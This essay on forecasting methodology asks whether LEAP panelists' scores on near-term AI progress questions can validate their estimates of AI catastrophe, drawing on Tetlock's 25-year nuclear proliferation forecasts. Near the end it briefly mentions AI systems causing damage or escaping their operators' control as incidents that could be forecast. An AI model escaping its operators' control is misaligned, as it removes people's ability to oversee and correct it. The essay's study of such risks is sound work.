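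Experts and superforecasters are harder to separate, because they gave about the same answer to roughly 70% of the questions that Murphy and colleagues compared. LEAP will ask about 200 questions over three years. Suppose FRI can score 100 of them by early 2031 and the two groups differ on 30. If their forecasts on those 30 are as far apart as 70% and 50%, the expected odds reach about 12 to 1. If they are only as far apart as 55% and 50%, the expected odds are 1.2 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

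Individual members differ much more than the groups do, since disagreement between experts makes up about half of the variance in the panel's forecasts. Members' scores can also show whether skill lasts. If 300 members have scores in both 2027 and 2030, 75 of them will be in the top quarter each time. By luck alone, about 19 people would be in the top quarter both times. If 30% of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill, about 29 would be, and FRI could tell these two results apart.

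So the case for the first claim looks good, provided that the questions are independent. They aren't.

### When every question depends on one trend

Suppose group A thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will keep improving quickly, and group B thinks the chance is 50%. FRI asks 100 questions, all of which resolve "yes" if AI improves quickly and "no" if it doesn't. If AI does improve quickly, each question favours group A by 1.4 to 1. Anyone who treats the questions as independent will multiply these 100 ratios and conclude that the evidence favours group A by about 400 trillion to 1. The right figure is still 1.4 to 1, because all 100 answers depend on the same outcome.

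LEAP's questions aren't that closely tied, but a moderate correlation is enough to do most of the damage. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 questions are worth about three, and no number of further questions would bring the total above 3.3. Two groups whose forecasts were half a standard deviation apart on every question would then end up at odds of about 1.5 to 1.

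Correlation also undermines the test of whether skill lasts. A member who expects fast progress on every question will be in the top quarter in 2027 if AI has advanced quickly, and again in 2030 if it continues to, even if her forecasts reflect only general optimism about AI.

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes two ways to interpret the forecasts that were too low between 2022 and 2026. Some experts suggest treating them all as one large correlated failure, after which forecasts may do better. Others suspect that AI is an exception to the usual rules. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, while people who reason from one big idea do badly. On AI, the idea that more computing power and data reliably produce better models may have worked better than caution.

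If the second explanation is right, high scores on AI questions will go to people whose method usually fails on other subjects. Nobody knows whether that method works for forecasting catastrophes.

FRI can recover some of the lost information by separating each member's general optimism from her ability to tell fast-moving areas from slow ones. For example, a member might have expected high benchmark scores, few driverless taxis and almost no sales of AI-discovered drugs. If all three forecasts prove accurate, she has shown that ability in a way that someone who expected fast progress everywhere hasn't. FRI could calculate how far each member's forecasts lie above or below the panel's on average, subtract that difference from her forecasts, and score the results. The adjusted scores would be noisier but much better evidence of skill.

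LEAP covers enough different areas to make this possible. In the early results, benchmark forecasts were too low, and the forecasts about taxis and drugs may be too high.

### Looking for a link between accuracy and worry

The second claim needs evidence that accurate members hold different views about catastrophe than less accurate ones, and a reason to think their views are better. FRI will probably start by correlating members' scores with their risk estimates, as it did for the tournament.

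With 300 members, chance produces a correlation between about -0.11 and 0.11 95% of the time, so FRI can detect only a correlation stronger than that. The threshold for the tournament's 169 participants was 0.15, so the larger panel helps only a little.

Noisy scores are the bigger problem, as they were in the tournament. FRI doesn't appear to have published the reliability of LEAP's scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from lasting skill, but suppose it is 0.3. If the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.2, FRI should expect to measure

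$$0.2 \times \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.11,$$

which is right at the limit. It would miss the link about half the time. If members' risk estimates are noisy too, as people's answers to vague questions tend to be, it would miss the link more often.

Four times as many independent questions would raise the reliability of the scores from 0.3 to about 0.63. A true correlation of 0.2 would then show up as 0.16, and FRI would detect it about four times in five. A null result in early 2028 would therefore be weak evidence against a correlation of 0.2, but a null result in 2031 could be fairly good evidence if the questions are varied enough.

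A link between accuracy and worry about catastrophe is much harder to detect within one group of panelists than across the whole panel. In wave 2, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people in industry. In a group of 60, a correlation has to exceed 0.25 to be detected. FRI therefore won't be able to tell whether accurate computer scientists are more worried than inaccurate ones unless the link is strong.

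FRI should also say in advance which correlation it will treat as the main one. Wave 9 asks each member for up to 18 catastrophe probabilities, covering different combinations of cause, date and pace of progress. Anyone who checks 18 correlations has a good chance of finding one that is statistically significant by luck.

Murphy and colleagues split members of the public into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, then compared their views on 68 forecasts about AI progress. The two halves did not differ significantly on 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. If accuracy were unrelated to views about AI, only about 5% of the comparisons should have differed significantly, so more accurate people do seem to see AI differently. But following them would not consistently lead a reader to expect more progress or less.

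Even a clear correlation between members' scores and their estimates of catastrophe would be hard to interpret. Members who expect fast progress could score well and also give higher estimates of catastrophe without being any better at judging how dangerous AI is.

In Wave 9's conditional questions, all members estimated the chance of catastrophe assuming rapid progress, so FRI can compare accurate and inaccurate members' estimates for the same pace of progress. If the accurate members still give higher estimates, their faster timelines can't be the explanation. If the difference disappears, the scores are informative only about the pace of progress.

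### Forecasts that researchers checked after 25 years

Whether skill survives a long wait is a question that researchers can study without any catastrophe. There has been surprisingly little to study.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, investigated for Open Philanthropy, which later funded LEAP, how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He found it hard to learn much from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Most forecasters gave no probabilities, few studies allowed a comparison with a simple baseline, and often nobody had planned to check the answers. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead, so they don't provide the missing evidence.

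LEAP avoids most of these faults, but even a precise question can become hard to check when the measure changes, as happened with FrontierMath.

Muehlhauser also pointed to forecasts, up to 25 years ahead, that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 from specialists and other well-educated observers. The last outcomes would be known by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), and they thank Muehlhauser for prodding them to do it.

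Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. The table gives average Brier scores. The baseline always forecasts the rate at which such changes actually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

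| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear status, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status, baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead lasted for 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened within that time, compared with 52% from the others, and raised fewer false alarms. This is the best available evidence that knowledge that helps over five years can still help over 25. On borders, specialists had no advantage at any point, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

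The study is too small to be strong evidence. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status, and only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists. They had about a minute per country and answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so they rounded most of their forecasts to zero. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Tetlock is also affiliated with FRI, which has an interest in the answer, though he and his colleagues openly acknowledge these faults.

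Another difference is that Tetlock and colleagues sorted people by field of study, while FRI wants to sort them by earlier scores. LEAP can test more directly whether people who score well early keep their lead. For example, FRI can check whether the members with the best FrontierMath forecasts for 2026 also made the best ones for 2031.

### The nuclear war forecasts

In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That question is the closest precedent for LEAP's catastrophe question, because the same people answered it and it concerns a related disaster with no recent examples.

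| Within | Nuclear specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war happened, so the specialists scored better over the first 25 years. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. They recommend the log score for questions about disasters because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss one that then happens. That would discourage complacency, but we can't use it to judge who was right while no disaster has happened.

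The two groups gave nearly the same estimates for 50 and 100 years ahead, so trusting the specialists because of their excellent record on proliferation would have made little difference to the forecast someone accepted.

The estimates also had little to do with the specialists' expertise. People who expected more countries to get the bomb did not think nuclear war was noticeably more likely. The correlations were between −0.07 and 0.15, although a sample of 34 people could easily miss a moderate link. Participants who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile tended to fear war more, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.77.

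AI may well be similar. Forecasting how soon systems become powerful is like forecasting which countries will get nuclear weapons, and forecasting whether people can control those systems is like forecasting whether deterrence will hold. A good record on the first kind of forecast may not test skill at the second. The analogy isn't exact, because more capable AI may also be harder to control, whereas an extra nuclear state doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence elsewhere. But the nuclear case is the only one in which researchers have been able to compare the two kinds of forecast after 25 years, and it counts against assuming that skill carries over.

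A forum post, *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, argues that the long-range answers in the 2022 tournament are more like opinion polls than predictions. That is a fair description of the 100-year forecasts of nuclear war, but it is too sweeping as a general view, since the proliferation forecasts beat a baseline that had the benefit of hindsight.

### A test that doesn't require waiting

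Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's forecasts for different dates were consistent with each other. If an event has chance $f$ in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is $1-(1-f)^T$. A 1% yearly risk, for example, becomes a 63% risk over a century. People usually raised their estimates too little as the period got longer. The nuclear specialists, who were the most accurate, also came closest to the formula.

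FRI could run this check on wave 9 now. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 0.3% between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 would add up to 1.6% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100. The experts' median answers were close to that, at 2% and 5%. At a constant yearly risk, the superforecasters' 0.1% for 2030 would become 0.5% by 2050 and 1.6% by 2100, but their medians were 0.88% and 2.4%, so they seem to expect the yearly risk to rise after 2030.

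Neither pattern is a mistake, because the danger from AI needn't be constant. The check would therefore identify only the worst cases, such as a member who gives the same probability for 2030 and 2100 without a good reason. Giving those members less weight would be a modest improvement however fast AI advances.

### Who is left to score

Attrition could hide a link between accuracy and worry about catastrophe. If the least accurate third of a 300-person panel left before answering the catastrophe questions, the remaining 200 would be more alike in skill, so a correlation of 0.11 would shrink to about 0.08. With fewer people, the smallest correlation the panel could detect would also rise from 0.11 to 0.14.

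The problem is less serious for LEAP than this suggests, because FRI can still score the 2025 forecasts of people who have left. Anyone who answered wave 9 can stay in the analysis even if they never fill in another survey. Only people who left before wave 9 are missing, and FRI could send them just the catastrophe questions.

FRI can also compare the scores of people who left with those of people who stayed, though it doesn't appear to have published this comparison. If the two groups are equally accurate, attrition probably hasn't distorted the test much. Attrition is more worrying in the 2022 tournament, where about half of the experts dropped out, so the 2025 result can't show how accuracy and worry were related among those who left.

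Attrition will matter more once members see their scores, because people who did badly may leave. Others may raise all their forecasts about AI, including those for catastrophe. If FRI then compared scores with the new estimates, it would find a link that its own feedback had helped create. The estimates from May and June 2026 would be safer to use, because members gave them before FRI had published any scores.

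### Weighting people by their scores

People who expect the scores to be informative about catastrophe forecasts would give accurate members more influence over the panel's estimate. As Tetlock and colleagues describe the reasoning, past accuracy is no guarantee, but giving it no weight means being certain that it has lost all its value, and forecasters should be wary of certainty.

Relying on the panel's most accurate members would probably change its forecast only a little. Suppose one standard deviation in members' risk estimates is a factor of ten, as in the surveys of AI researchers, and better scores go with more worry at a measured correlation of 0.11. The most accurate quarter of the panel would then typically give estimates about 1.4 times as high as the whole panel's. The panel's figure for 2050 would move from 2% to 2.8%, or to about 1.4% if the accurate members were the less worried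 ones. Using the average of members' answers instead of the median could easily change it more.

FRI could test this position by setting the weights from the 2027 scores, applying them to the forecasts for 2030, and checking whether the weighted median is more accurate than the ordinary one. If it isn't, there is no reason to use the weights for the 2100 forecasts. If it is, supporters would still need to show that accurate members differ from the rest in how dangerous they think rapid progress would be.

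### Keeping equal weights

The alternative is to ignore scores when combining members' catastrophe estimates, as FRI does in its published medians. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median combines forecasts well in many settings. Similarly, few weighting methods beat a plain average on the economists' panels.

Tetlock and colleagues found a hint that equal weights work especially well for long-range forecasts. They compared simple averaging with a more complex method that tries to work out what each forecaster knows that the others don't. The complex method did better at 5 and 10 years, but averaging was slightly ahead at 25. One explanation is that specialised knowledge loses its value over time, leaving differences between forecasters that are mostly noise, which averaging is good at cancelling.

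Equal weights give a careless member as much say as a careful one. The 2022 tournament's scores clearly separated the worst forecasters from the rest but couldn't rank the good ones. A sensible compromise would be to drop members who do very badly in both 2027 and 2030, after FRI has removed the effect of general optimism, and weight everyone else equally. Supporters of equal weights should stop weighting the remaining members equally if the top quarter in 2027 is also clearly ahead on the 2030 questions after the same adjustment.

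### Using scores only as evidence about pace

Others would use the scores to decide whose forecasts of AI progress to believe and then estimate the danger separately. Questions about benchmark scores or work hours don't test whether people can keep capable systems under control, so a forecaster could be right about every capability for ten years and still be wrong about control.

On this view, the scores could still change the catastrophe estimate, within limits. The experts' medians in wave 9 are consistent with a 25% chance of rapid progress, if moderate progress is about as dangerous as slow progress. If we concluded from the scores that the bullish members were right and the chance is 50%, the overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would rise from 2% to 3%. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 5%.

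Evidence about pace is also useful for planning, whatever one thinks about catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments tie their plans to visible triggers, such as AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. A panel with tested forecasts could help governments estimate when such a trigger will come.

Of the three positions, this one fits the current evidence best. The specialists had a good record on proliferation, but they didn't come to a different view of nuclear war a century ahead as a result. In the 2022 tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk still differed about sixfold after both groups assumed the same date for artificial general intelligence. Both results suggest that beliefs about pace and danger are partly separate, so evidence for one should count only partly as evidence for the other.

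The best way to test whether skill at forecasting AI capabilities extends to harm would be to score forecasts of harm. Wave 9's questions about cybercrime losses and government restrictions on AI releases will help, and Murphy and colleagues also planned waves on AI incidents and safety. If the members who forecast capabilities well are also better than the rest at forecasting how often AI systems cause damage or escape their operators' control, then the skill does extend to harm, and weighting catastrophe estimates by score would be much easier to defend.

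Real incidents are much smaller than a catastrophe, so even this would leave catastrophe forecasts partly untested. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest using simulations, because researchers can run a simulated war or market many times and learn the true chance of each outcome. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI is already testing AI forecasters with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from any saved position. Having LEAP's members forecast some of the same games would show whether those who forecast ordinary events well are also good at judging rare collapses. Results from a game may not carry over to the real world, but FRI could have them years before 2031.
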